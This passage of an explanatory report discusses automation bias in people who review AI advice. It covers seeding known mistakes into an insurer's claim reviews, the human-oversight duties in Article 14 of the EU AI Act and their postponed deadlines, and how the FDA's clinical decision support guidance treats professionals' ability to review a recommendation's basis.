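The participants had no AI advice, and their prizes depended on the known-answer images, so seeding mistakes quietly and without feedback may have less effect. But the insurer should still watch how many mistakes it seeds relative to the system's own. A handler who reviews 500 claims a month with a system that is right 80% of the time already meets about 100 mistakes, so ten more make little difference. If the system were right 98% of the time, ten seeded mistakes would double the total.

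Rare problems are easy to miss. In an earlier laboratory experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51% of cancerous cells when only one image in ten showed one. If rare mistakes in advice are similarly easy to miss, deliberately adding some and telling handlers afterwards could keep them alert. But the insurer could then no longer use the added mistakes to measure how handlers behave without them, so it would have to choose which purpose matters more or use separate groups.

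Seeded cases also need safeguards. The software must stop a seeded claim before anyone is paid, and staff should know that some claims are seeded, even if they don't know which. A fake patient in a hospital's live records could be dangerous, so practice sessions with old cases are a safer substitute.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes certain uses in areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Suppliers must provide a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

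- understand what the system can and can't do
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

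A high trust score would be poor evidence of compliance with Article 14, which doesn't mention trust scores. Users who trust a system completely may be the least aware of automation bias. But the article doesn't require a test of reliance either. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that suppliers have to enable awareness of the bias, which is different from preventing it. A supplier might comply by training users to recognise automation bias, even if those users kept accepting wrong advice.

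Laux and Ruschemeier also think the duty will be hard to enforce, because proving that someone over-relied on a system requires knowing the right answer, and for many decisions nobody knows it. They object that the duty to enable awareness falls on the supplier, while over-reliance also depends on things the buyer controls, such as how the work is organised. They suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. A test with known answers would make over-reliance easier to prove, at least for decisions like insurance claims, and a buyer could require one in the contract whether or not the law does.

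### What the US guidance asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. On 6 January 2026, it replaced its 2022 guidance on software that advises health professionals with a new version, which the law firm Cooley describes in its briefing *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). On 29 January, the FDA replaced that version with the current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

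The FDA's non-binding guidance explains which software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria that Congress set in 2016. The fourth is that the software is intended to let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. For this criterion, the FDA recommends describing in plain language how the developers built and tested the software, what data they used and how the software performed in clinical studies. It also recommends showing relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

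The FDA doesn't consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. Software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion however good its explanations are, so adding heatmaps to a chest X-ray can't exempt a product.

The FDA adds that developers may sometimes need usability testing to check that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation. A trust score wouldn't show this, since a doctor can trust advice without being able to review it. A test that includes wrong advice would give better evidence, because doctors who can review the basis for advice should catch at least some of the mistakes. But the FDA doesn't ask for such a test in its guidance, and it lets developers use other approaches. A hospital therefore shouldn't take a product's exemption as evidence that its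 explanations help doctors reject bad advice.
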